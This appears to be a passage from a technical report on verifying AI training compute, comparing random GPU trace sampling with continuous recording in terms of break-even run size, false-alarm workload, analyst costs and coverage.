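With 6 GPU-hours per trace (*c* = 0.25) and *q* = 0.5, the break-even point is a run of about 75 GPU-days, far too small to count as large-scale training. A pessimistic 61 GPU-hours per trace and a sensitivity of 0.1 raise it to about 3,800 GPU-days, or 1.3 × 10²³ calculations. Random traces could therefore use more GPU time than the other scheme, but only for fairly small runs that are hard to recognise.

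People also have to investigate false alarms. With the error rates assumed earlier for 30-second traces, and with 95% of the permitted fine-tuning registered, about 1.4% of samples would raise a false alarm. That is two false alarms a week at 21 traces a day, and 28 a day at 2,070 traces a day. If one analyst could resolve 200 cases a year, two a week would take up about half of one analyst's year, and 28 a day would require about 52 analysts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. Even at the bottom of that range, 52 analysts would cost $26 million a year, which could easily exceed the value of the computing time lost to the traces.

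Continuous recording costs much more than random sampling, but it does not depend on chance. Every listed GPU in a run leaves a record, so the inspector can look for runs far below 10²³ calculations. The record also covers complete cycles of reinforcement learning, including the updates that a short trace would often miss. With random traces, the inspector of the 10²⁵ run has an average of three recognised traces and still has to find the other GPUs in the job, whereas a continuous record already covers all the listed ones. Continuous recording does not help with machines missing from the list or readings that the operator has falsified.
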